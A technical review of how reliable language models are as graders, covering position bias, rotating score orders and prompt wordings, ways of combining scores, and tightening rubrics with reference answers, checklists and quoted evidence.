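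The results didn't transfer well between tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell from 0.57 on MT-Bench to 0.23 on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position much on MT-Bench (0.01) but clearly favoured the second on DevBench (0.22). Adding a third answer to the comparison also reduced consistency, though much more for some graders than others. GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.68, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34.

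Shi and colleagues conclude that answer length hardly matters and the quality gap matters a lot. The second finding is partly a result of their method. They infer the quality gap from the graders' own win rates and count each inconsistent pair as a tie, so a model with many flipped verdicts looks close in quality to its opponent. The MT-Bench comparison with LLaMA-13B still suggests that the effect is real, because LLaMA-13B also scores well behind on other benchmarks.

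Newer graders still change their pick between close answers when the order is swapped. In April 2026 Lech Mazur launched the LLM Position Bias Benchmark, in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. On pairs where it committed to a winner, the median model changed its pick 45% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so most often, at 66%. Averaged over models, the story shown first won 63% of the time and scored 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale. Mistral Large 3 favored the story shown second.

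These rates are weak evidence about pairs that differ substantially, because two light edits of one story may be about equally good. They are more relevant to comparisons between strong models, whose answers are often close in quality. The rates also cover only decisive pairs. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but reached a decision on only 55% of the pairs.

### Letting the grader call a tie

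When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option so that the grader could call close pairs a tie, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. With a forced choice, verdicts had flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. Outright reversals fell to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs the grader called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek V3.1's disagreement in that layout rose from 53.2% to 69.8% even though it chose "Equal" on just one of 1,200 pairs, so merely offering the option changed its other choices.

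The "Equal" option worked better when the grader judged one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. Zarei and colleagues report that adding both the option and the written analysis to criterion-by-criterion grading cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. Without them, criterion-by-criterion grading was less consistent in most settings than a plain question about overall quality. Compared with that plain question with a forced choice, the full procedure had less disagreement in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, which used GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%.

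The gain in consistency also came with far fewer winners. For GPT-OSS-120B with the article first, disagreement fell from 25.2% to 11.4%, but the share of comparisons with the same winner in both orders fell from 74.8% to 25.0%. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties in both orders. Nobody checked whether people would call these summaries equal, so the ties may be correct, or the model may be choosing a tie when the decision is hard. Evaluators should therefore report the share of pairs with a consistent winner alongside the disagreement rate.

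### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias might come partly from the way language models read. A model usually processes text from left to right, so it can draw on the first answer when reading the second, but not the reverse. Some methods change this attention mechanism so that the model processes each answer without regard to which came earlier. They then arrange the answers by how strongly the model attends to them, not by their place in the prompt. The verdict no longer depends on the order the evaluator chose, and no second call is needed. But, as Shi and colleagues point out, these methods need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with most commercial graders.

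Access to a grader's internal activations may also reduce the number of calls needed for swapping. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations from a single call to predict whether the verdict would flip in the other order. For all four graders tested, the classifiers predicted flips better than a baseline that didn't use activations. An evaluator could use such a classifier to make the second call only where a flip is likely.

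### Score options as a multiple-choice list

Order can also affect pointwise grading, where the grader scores a single answer. A rubric that describes scores 1 to 5 on successive lines is effectively a multiple-choice question, and the grader may favour an option because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues measured this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), using six open-weight graders and four datasets.

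Their method rotates the options so that every score appears equally often in every place. Five scores give ten orders:

| Rotations of the rising list | Rotations of the falling list |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 5 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 4 3 2 1 5 |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 3 2 1 5 4 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 2 1 5 4 3 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 1 5 4 3 2 |

Only the order of the score descriptions changes, so a 5 means the same thing wherever its description appears. The evaluator grades each reply under all ten orders and averages the scores. Without position bias, the grader would pick each place in the list 20% of the time across the ten orders, regardless of the replies' quality.

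The direction of the bias depended on the model. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position (27.8%, against 16.8% for the last), and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Neither a higher temperature nor more reasoning removed the bias. Telling the grader to ignore the order left the bias at 99% of its original strength, while adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced it to 66%.

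Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate replies per prompt, once with the balanced orders and once with the usual 1-to-5 list. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the grader and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased grader, it differed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because a grader mostly gives whole-number scores when the list stays the same, so several candidates can tie for first. Averaging over ten orders usually separates them.

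It is less clear whether rotation makes scores more accurate. The balanced orders correlated better with human ratings than the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset, by up to 0.083, and never did detectably worse. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%, so three to five random orders are enough for most purposes.

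Xu and colleagues wanted to know how much of the gain came from removing bias and how much from averaging away noise, so they also graded each reply ten times in the fixed order. Both methods then averaged ten scores. Averaging in the fixed order gave only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders. But the default temperature was zero, at which a grader gives nearly the same score each time, so this baseline couldn't show how much averaging alone would help.

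The evidence supports using several orders, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from averaging or from reducing position bias. Xu and colleagues take the match between random and balanced orders as a sign that it comes from averaging. But ten random orders also remove most of the position bias, because they spread each score over all the places in the list. A better control would repeat the fixed order at a higher temperature, where the readings vary.

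### The order of criteria

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, the order of the criteria can also matter. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in the same way and found that a criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The difference between a criterion's best and worst place averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and reached 0.80 for Qwen3.5 9B on SummEval. For stories, the same grader scored engagement about half a point higher when it was listed first.

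Rotating the criteria improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 cases, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones. When the list is short, it is simpler to score each criterion in a separate call, which removes the order. For four criteria, this takes four calls, compared with eight for the full rotation.

### Which end of the scale is best

The numbers on a scale can affect the grade even when the lines stay in a fixed order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, replaced "5 = Excellent" with "1 = Excellent" and reversed the rest of the scale. On a five-point scale, a grader that follows the descriptions should give the same result both ways once the reversed score is subtracted from 6.

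They also graded everything twice with the ordinary scale, because some disagreement would occur without any reversal. The measure of bias is the difference:

$$\text{deficit} = \text{agreement between repeats} - \text{agreement after reversal}$$

Measured against this baseline, reversal affected Gemma 4 31B more than GPT-5.4 on SummEval, although both matched their own scores about equally often after reversal (80.8% and 81.9% of the time). On plain repeats, Gemma agreed with itself 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4. Across seven graders and five benchmarks, agreement was lower after reversal than on plain repeats in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than 2 points in 30. Reversal can also affect rankings. On BiGGen-Bench, a set of tasks with a separate rubric for each item, GPT-4o-mini's rankings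 of the models before and after reversal had a correlation of only 0.29.

The deficit shows that the two scales give different results, but not which one is wrong. Most rating scales put the best score at the top, so the grader may make more mistakes with the reversed version. Averaging the two directions could then mix an accurate score with a less accurate one.

The average of the ordinary and reversed-scale scores agreed better with human ratings than a single ordinary score in 13 of 14 cases, and nine of those improvements were statistically clear. The gains in correlation were small, at most 0.04. On three benchmarks that compare pairs of replies, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. Part of that rise may come from finer scores, since averaging two whole numbers allows half points and breaks ties. For Gemma 4 31B, a second score on the ordinary scale would have changed little, because the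 model gave the same score on 91% to 98% of repeats. Its gains on those benchmarks, up to 3 percentage points, must therefore come from the reversal or from the finer scores that the reversal makes possible.

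## Rotating the wording of the grading prompt

An evaluator can balance order effects exactly, because two answers have only two orders and five score options can be rotated through ten. A grading instruction can be phrased in too many ways to test them all, so an evaluator who rotates the wording uses a sample of phrasings and hopes that their average is close to the average over all of them.

The evaluator writes several prompts that ask for the same judgment, checks that they do, grades every reply with each prompt and combines the scores. Suppose five prompts give a reply the scores 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The usual ways of combining them are:

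- Mean: the reply gets 3.6.
- Most common score: it gets 4.
- Majority only: more than half of the prompts have to give the same score. Only two of the five gave a 4, so the reply gets no score and drops out.
- Majority, otherwise mean: it gets 3.6, because no score has a majority.

### Checking that the prompts ask the same thing

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends changing only the phrasing and keeping the rubric, the material to grade, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method constant. The paired prompts in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) differ very little. In one pair, the first prompt begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and the second begins "Is the following statement accurate?", and both require a yes or no answer.

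They use a program to check that both prompts in a pair allow the same answers, give "yes" the same meaning, use vocabulary that fits the task and are not near-duplicates. An earlier version of their benchmark had a pair in which "yes" had opposite meanings. One prompt asked whether a reply contained errors, so "no" meant that the reply was accurate, and a grader that answered both prompts correctly seemed to contradict itself. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every grader, which suggested that the prompt was at fault.

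A program can't confirm that two prompts set the same standard, and people may miss differences too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of each grading prompt. Human annotators gave the variants an average of 76 out of 100 for setting the same task. Yet for grading general quality, the original prompt lists creativity and depth, one variant lists accuracy and completeness, and another lists clarity and usefulness, so a reply could deserve different scores under these prompts.

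### What averaging over wordings removes

Rotating the wording helps if each wording adds a different error that is unrelated to the quality of the reply. These errors then partly cancel when the scores are averaged, but any error common to every wording remains.

In Kishore's worked example, five gradings with the same prompt left an error variance of 0.300. Spending the same five calls on five wordings gives

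$$0.154 + \frac{0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108}{5} = 0.200$$

Rotation does better here because each new wording is also a new run, so it also reduces the random noise. With one grader, the variance can't fall below 0.154, the part that comes from the choice of grader. The calculation also treats all the wordings as equally good. If four of the five are worse than the original, the average may be worse too.

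Evaluators need more than a few prompts to measure the size of the wording effect. Zhu found that three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate.

### How often a new wording changes the score

Yagubyan's two-prompt test was too small to settle this. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 graders on 880 items. Each item went to the grader four times, twice with each of two wordings. To avoid counting random noise as an effect of wording, they subtracted the grader's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across the two wordings. Nearly all the graders ran at temperature zero. The table leaves out cases in which a grader agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

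| Task | What the grader decides | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Which of two replies is better | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 3.4 points |

Several of the graders come from the same developer and may share weaknesses. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest loss they had decided would matter.

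Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which has more neighbouring scores to move to. Grouping the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss to 7.4 points. Most of the changes on the full scale were to an adjacent score.

A noisy grader can look insensitive to wording on this measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 20.6 points of agreement on coherence when called directly, but only 12.4 inside an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches and gave no control over temperature. Its agreement with itself on an unchanged prompt was 99.8% when called directly but 68.4% in the harness, so it had less agreement to lose there.

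Replies without a readable verdict can also look like an effect of wording. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded relevance, 33% of its replies to one set of prompts had no usable verdict, compared with 12% for the other set. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a similar problem when they reworded the questions given to the models being tested. Under a fixed scoring rule, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts. When a model graded the answers instead, the standard deviation between prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. Evaluators should therefore count unusable verdicts separately before attributing a difference to the wording.

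Small changes in scores may not matter much. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, removed the list of valid scores from a prompt for grading how complete a summary is. About 30% of scores changed by one point, though some of this may be noise, since they didn't also rerun the original prompt. For 439 of 495 summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores under the two prompts either both matched the human score or both missed it.

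Li and colleagues' system predicts how reliable each grader will be on each item and uses those predictions to pick a panel. With the new prompt, roughly half of the predictions for Gemini 2.5 Pro moved by 0.1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, but on average 3.5 of the panel's 4 members stayed the same. Li and colleagues call the system highly robust to the change in prompt. That seems fair for the panel, but an evaluator with a single grader would still see the 30% of scores change.

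### The Prompt Lottery experiment

Subasic and colleagues found much larger effects. They combined 12 datasets and six kinds of grading task into 33 configurations, and ran each with five models and five prompts, for a total of 825 conditions. The graders were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all at a temperature close to zero.

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and compared it with two baselines. When the graders saw the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. When ten people rated 650 items under the reworded instructions, with at least three people per item, it was 0.80. (A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, put the human figure at only 0.63.)

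The headline result for graders under reworded prompts is 0.24. This seems to include disagreement between the five models as well, because the breakdown by model and task averages 0.40. That is still far below both baselines. The averages by task were:

- 0.69 for whether the evidence supports an answer
- 0.47 for whether an answer is correct
- 0.26 to 0.39 for four yes-or-no questions about dialogue
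- 0.28 for general quality on a ten-point scale

Subasic and colleagues conclude that objective tasks are more stable, but the tasks with the best agreement also had the closest paraphrases, which may explain this instead. The five prompts about evidence have almost the same meaning, while the prompts about general quality use different criteria. For dialogue, some prompts use "understandable" as the criterion and others use "clear and easy to comprehend", which they acknowledge may set a higher standard.

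The low kappas for the dialogue questions probably also reflect rare labels. On yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt gave the same answer as the majority of the five prompts 94.7% of the time.

Nothing about a prompt predicted whether it would work well. Prompts with more similar meanings, as measured by a language model, didn't produce grades that agreed more often. No style of role description, criteria layout or vocabulary consistently raised agreement, and the prompt that best matched human scores differed between datasets. The original prompt ranked third or fourth of five, but its correlation with human scores was at most 0.02 below that of the best prompt. An evaluator therefore gains little by searching for the best wording, which is a reason to use several.

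### When rankings change

Subasic and colleagues also used the five prompts to rank four models, with 100 samples per task and one fixed grader. The results varied widely:

| Task | Rank positions that changed between prompts | Rewordings that changed the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers about short passages (SQuAD v2) | 43.3% | 3 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 40.0% | 2 of 4 |
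| General quality, persona-based dialogue | 10.0% | 2 of 4 |
| Dialogue quality (Topical-Chat) | 10.0% | 1 of 4 |
| General quality, everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | 0% | 0 of 4 |

Rankings changed most on correctness, where the graders' individual scores were fairly consistent, and never on everyday dialogue, where individual scores varied a lot between the general-quality prompts. Whether a ranking changes depends on how far apart the models are. A few changed scores can reorder four strong models that answer simple questions about equally well, while a clearly better model can stay ahead even when every prompt shifts the scores. The 43% figure therefore shows a risk for closely matched models and can't be applied to rankings in general.

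### Which way of combining works best

Subasic and colleagues recommend the majority-only rule, because it gave the highest correlation with human scores on all three datasets that had them:

| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Most common score | Mean | Majority only | Majority, otherwise mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
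| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

But the majority-only column covers fewer replies than the others. Across the tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of replies had no majority and were dropped. These are probably the hard ones, so the correlation would tend to rise even if the rule didn't improve the remaining scores. A fair comparison would use the mean on the same replies.

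The last column is closer to a fair test, because it keeps every reply and uses the mean where there is no majority. This method does better than the plain mean only on Upheld, where the two have identical 95% intervals (0.48 to 0.62), and it does worse on the other two datasets. The evidence therefore favours the mean for scoring a full set of replies. The lack of a majority is still a useful sign that a person should look at the reply.

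Taking the most common score did worse than using the original prompt alone on two of the three datasets. One likely reason is that it throws away information. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 both become 3, even though their means are 3.8 and 2.2.

### Rotating or repeating

Averaging over five wordings beat the original prompt on all three datasets, by 0.05 to 0.12, but used five times as many calls. Subasic and colleagues didn't test running the original prompt five times and averaging the results, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from repeated grading.

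Repeating a prompt at a temperature near zero changes little, so a fair test would need a higher temperature. At temperature 0.7, agreement between repeats of a fixed prompt fell to 0.39, almost the same as the 0.40 between different wordings. Five such repeats would give the evaluator about as much variation to average over as different wordings would.

Repeating the same prompt is also simpler, because there are no extra prompts to write and check. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a version that requests eight scores for a reply in a single call and averages them. But repeating only reduces random noise. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that extra votes from one grader helped more on coding tasks, where verdicts were unstable, than on research tasks. Rotating the wording can also correct a consistent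 mistake, if the mistake depends on the wording.

An evaluator with a small set of human labels can compare rotating the wording with repeating a single wording by running five wordings once each and one wording five times, all at the same temperature. If the results match the labels equally well, repeating one wording is the easier choice.

### Using fewer calls

Grading every reply with five prompts is expensive, so Subasic and colleagues trained a small language model on 369,625 examples to predict whether the original prompt's score would match the majority. When the model predicts a match, the evaluator accepts that score and skips the other prompts. In testing, the model correctly identified 69.4% of the replies that needed no further grading and 85.1% of those that did.

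They calculate that this reduces the average from five calls per reply to 1.99. The first step is to stop as soon as three prompts agree, which alone brings the average down to about 4.25. The second is to let the predictor skip the extra calls:

$$0.694 \times 1 + 0.306 \times 4.25 = 1.99$$

This formula assumes that 69.4% of all replies stop after one call, but the predictor clears 69.4% only of the replies that need no further grading. On tasks with more than two possible scores, the original prompt matched a majority on just 44% of replies. The predictor would clear 69.4% of these and, by mistake, 14.9% of the other 56%, or 39% of all replies. The average is then

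$$0.39 \times 1 + 0.61 \times 4.25 = 2.98$$

The saving is about 40%, not the reported 60%. The method may still be worthwhile in a very large evaluation, but most evaluators won't have hundreds of thousands of graded examples to train on. Stopping early needs no training and saves 15%, but it only works for majority-based rules.

Subasic and colleagues also read the 44% figure as showing that more than half of single-prompt scores disagree with the consensus. But 41% of replies had no majority score to disagree with, so the original prompt apparently disagreed with a majority on only about 15% of replies.

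### Prompts that change the question

Some changes to a grading prompt look like rewording but alter the standard. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compares a "flexible" prompt, which accepts equivalent wording in a reply, with a "strict" one, which requires the reply to meet each criterion explicitly and in full. A reply that conveys the right idea in different words should pass under the flexible prompt but may fail under the strict one. Averaging the two grades produces a result that matches neither standard, so the evaluator should pick one prompt.

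The default score is another example. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six graders assess how well models planned a series of calls to software tools, and compared the grades with a scoring program's. When the graders had no reference answer, the standard prompt made full marks the default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement with the program on hard tasks by 5.6 percentage points for plans by SmolLM3 3B, a weak model, but by only 0.4 for plans by Llama 3.3 70B. The full-marks default had hidden many of the weaker model's mistakes, so the measured gap between the models depends on which prompt is used.

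Changing the output format can have a similar effect. Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that asked for a separate score on each of four criteria. With Qwen3 32B grading Llama 3.3 70B, the structured prompt improved agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With QwQ 32B grading SmolLM3 3B, it improved agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Both the grader and the graded model differed between the two tests, so the results don't show which change caused the difference.

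*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* points to the grader as one cause. On mathematics, particular combinations of grader and prompting strategy accounted for 29.7% of the variance in scores, more than the choice of grader alone (22.2%). An improvement measured with one grader may not carry over to another, so an evaluator who changes the format or the strategy should test the new prompt on the grader that will use it.

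## Tightening the rubric

Evaluators who tighten the rubric deliberately change the grading standard, which a new default score can also change by accident. They assume that the grader makes mistakes because the standard is vague and the grader fills the gaps with its own preferences.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case where this assumption holds. They had Claude models grade security reports on invented cloud accounts in which they had planted weaknesses. Twelve reports left out one of the planted weaknesses. When the prompt asked for a verdict without telling the models to check for completeness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all twelve, Haiku 5.5 ten and Opus 5.5 nine. With six hand-written checks per account, Sonnet caught every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones.

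When the error has another cause, a clearer standard does little. It won't help a grader that can't follow the proof it is marking.

### Rewriting a vague safety criterion

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I clean my bath with bleach and vinegar together?" The chatbot replies, "Yes, both are great cleaners. Wear gloves and open a window." The rubric has one line: "Is the reply safe? Score it from 1 to 5." One grader might give this reply a 4 for its precautions, while another might give it a 1 because mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas.

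Five changes make the criterion tighter:

| Change | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | "Mixing bleach with vinegar releases chlorine gas, which is toxic." |
| Yes/no checks | (1) Does the reply tell the user not to mix bleach and vinegar? (2) Does it state that the mixture gives off a toxic gas? (3) Does it avoid suggesting that the user mix bleach with anything except water? |
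| Defined levels | Safe: yes to all three. Partly safe: no to check 2 only. Unsafe: no to check 1 or check 3. |
| Quoted evidence | "Copy the sentence that supports your answer." |
| One criterion per call | Each check goes to the grader in its own prompt, and a program works out the level. |

The reply about gloves fails the first check, so it should come out as unsafe whichever grader reads it.

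### Adding a reference answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured how much the reference answer contributes compared with the rest of the rubric, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six answer sheets and then served as the six graders. Lin added an empty sheet and a sheet with the official answers as anchors. Each grader marked all eight sheets three times, giving 3,456 verdicts.

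The graders scored the anchors correctly, giving the empty sheet zero every time and the official answers an average of 99% of full marks. On the other six sheets, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. Two larger models from the same families, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores.

Lin measures reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

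$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}$ is the variance in leniency between graders, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ covers everything else, such as noise. An ICC of 1 means all graders give each answer the same score. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this version of the ICC falls when one grader is consistently harsher than another.

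Like the reliability coefficient in Zhu's simulations, the ICC falls when the answers are alike. Suppose the grading errors have a standard deviation of 0.06 of full marks. The ICC is 0.93 if the answers themselves have a standard deviation of 0.22, but only 0.34 if they have one of 0.043. Something similar happened on six questions, mostly free writing, for which the exam boards publish no marking scheme. The graders gave all the answers nearly the same mark, so the ICC was 0.47, compared with at least 0.94 on the other questions, even though the graders disagreed no more than they did on questions with detailed rubrics.

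Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference: the ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without them. Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks, because the graders now had to work out the answers themselves. They managed this on a mathematics question and a civics question, where they separated good answers from bad just as well as before. On questions where they could check answers only against the official one, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its former size.

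On these exams, then, the graders' errors came more from missing knowledge than from a vague standard. This result may not carry over to tasks without a right answer. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and the graders gave all six versions of each essay nearly the same mark whatever the rubric contained. Lin's comparison of how well the graders separated answers used only five questions. No person marked any of the sheets, so the ICC measures only how well the graders agreed with one another, and a human examiner might have disagreed with them all.

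A reference answer also makes graders less likely to give almost everything a high score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored each answer in a pair separately, without a reference. It gave a higher score to the answer GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of pairs and the same score to both answers in another 42.5%.

However, a reference answer can be incomplete. If the reference for the bread question mentions only yeast, a grader may mark down a correct answer about baking soda. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders of short factual answers give too much credit to wrong answers when they have no reference, and too little to correct answers that the references omit when they rely only on references. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*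 (2024) cites two earlier studies in which reference answers made grading worse, especially on problems with several steps. The evaluator can reduce this risk by listing several acceptable answers and telling the grader to accept equivalents.

### Defining the score levels

If the rubric doesn't define a 5, each grader applies its own standard. Asgari and colleagues graded their security reports on a generic 1-to-5 scale and passed only those that scored 5. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Under the hand-written checks, all three passed at least 95.8% of the same reports, so the differences mostly reflect how readily each model gives a 5.

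*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and concluded that graders need both a reference answer and a description of each score to agree well with people. Written reasoning added little once the criteria were detailed. Lin found that the levels made no difference, but that study measured how well graders agreed with each other, on exam questions that mostly had an official answer. The tasks in *An Empirical Study* were more open-ended, and a reference answer was only one of many good replies.

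Marked examples are another way to show what a score means. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added background information and three marked essays (one good, one average and one poor) to the prompt. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose on every criterion, for instance from 0.45 to 0.55 on word choice for one essay question. Llama 3.1 70B didn't benefit consistently, and on the same question its correlation fell on four of five criteria.

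The number of levels matters too. Across six benchmarks, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on one from 0 to 10. Xu and colleagues showed that the order in which the rubric lists the levels can also shift scores.

### Splitting a criterion into yes/no checks

A broad criterion such as "fluency" covers several things at once, and graders may weigh them differently. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, replace each broad criterion with a checklist in four steps:

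1. People divide the criterion into parts, such as grammar and completeness. When a model did this, it often mixed up criteria, for example coherence and fluency.
2. People write a yes/no question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"
3. A model adds further questions, then removes duplicates and any question where "yes" would not mean better quality.
4. The grader answers all the questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

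Lee and colleagues compared this with G-Eval, a common method in which the grader gives one score per criterion. They used 12 graders on news summaries (SummEval) and dialogue (Topical-Chat), and measured the graders' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does.

| | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between graders, summaries | 0.09 | 0.48 |
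| Agreement between graders, dialogue | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Average correlation with human scores, summaries | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average correlation with human scores, dialogue | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Agreement between graders rose far more than agreement with people. The change in correlation also depended on the grader. On summaries, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo. On dialogue, it fell from 0.58 to 0.47 for Mistral Small.

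Counting every check equally can hide a serious fault. In the bleach example, a reply could warn the user not to mix bleach and vinegar and mention the toxic gas, but then suggest mixing bleach with ammonia instead. It would fail only the third check and score 0.67, the same as a reply that gave the right warning without explaining why. The tightened criterion therefore has a rule for combining the checks.

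Later results for checklists are mixed. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested CheckEval with four graders on four datasets, and CheckEval matched human scores less well than a single direct score in 7 of 16 cases. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists do not always help. Some of the questions that lowered agreement with people closely resembled questions people had written, so human-written questions may not be useful either.

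### Requiring quoted evidence

Requiring a grader to quote the reply makes it harder to give credit for something the reply doesn't contain. Hong and colleagues built this requirement into a system called RULERS. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which stays fixed for the whole task. For each item, the grader answers 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text. The system then uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the scale human graders use.

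The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. With GPT-4o-mini grading student essays, RULERS reached 0.71, compared with 0.46 for a single direct score. RULERS had the best result in 14 of the 16 combinations of grader and dataset.

Much of that advantage comes from the human-scored examples, which the competing methods did not use in this comparison. When Hong and colleagues gave direct scoring the same adjustment, its result on the essays rose from 0.46 to 0.54, which closed about a third of the gap with RULERS. On a set of summaries, with only 100 human-scored examples, adjusted direct scoring beat RULERS 0.37 to 0.34.

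The evidence requirement contributed less. Removing it lowered the essay result from 0.71 to 0.68, a drop smaller than the standard error of the 0.68 figure (0.04). Results also fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on the other three datasets, so the effect is probably real but small.

Checking that a quotation exists doesn't show that it supports the verdict. A grader could answer "yes" to the first bleach check and quote "open a window", which is in the reply but doesn't warn against mixing. Some answers also have no passage to quote. A "yes" to the third check means the reply contains no dangerous suggestion, so the evaluator can ask for a quotation only when the answer is "no".

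### Grading one criterion per call

Putting the whole checklist in one prompt is cheaper, and Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from it in a pilot test. Huynh and colleagues found a large loss when graders answered yes/no questions about whether a reply followed its instructions. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.46 with one question per call and 0.17 with all the questions in one call. Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same drop. When the questions came together, the graders strongly favoured "yes". On essays the difference was smaller, and GPT-4o did better on a few criteria with everything in one call.

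*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured rubric interference, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt. The test graded each criterion alone and then alongside the rest, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria. But each conversation had up to ten criteria, and all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Noise explains little of this, since repeated gradings with the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

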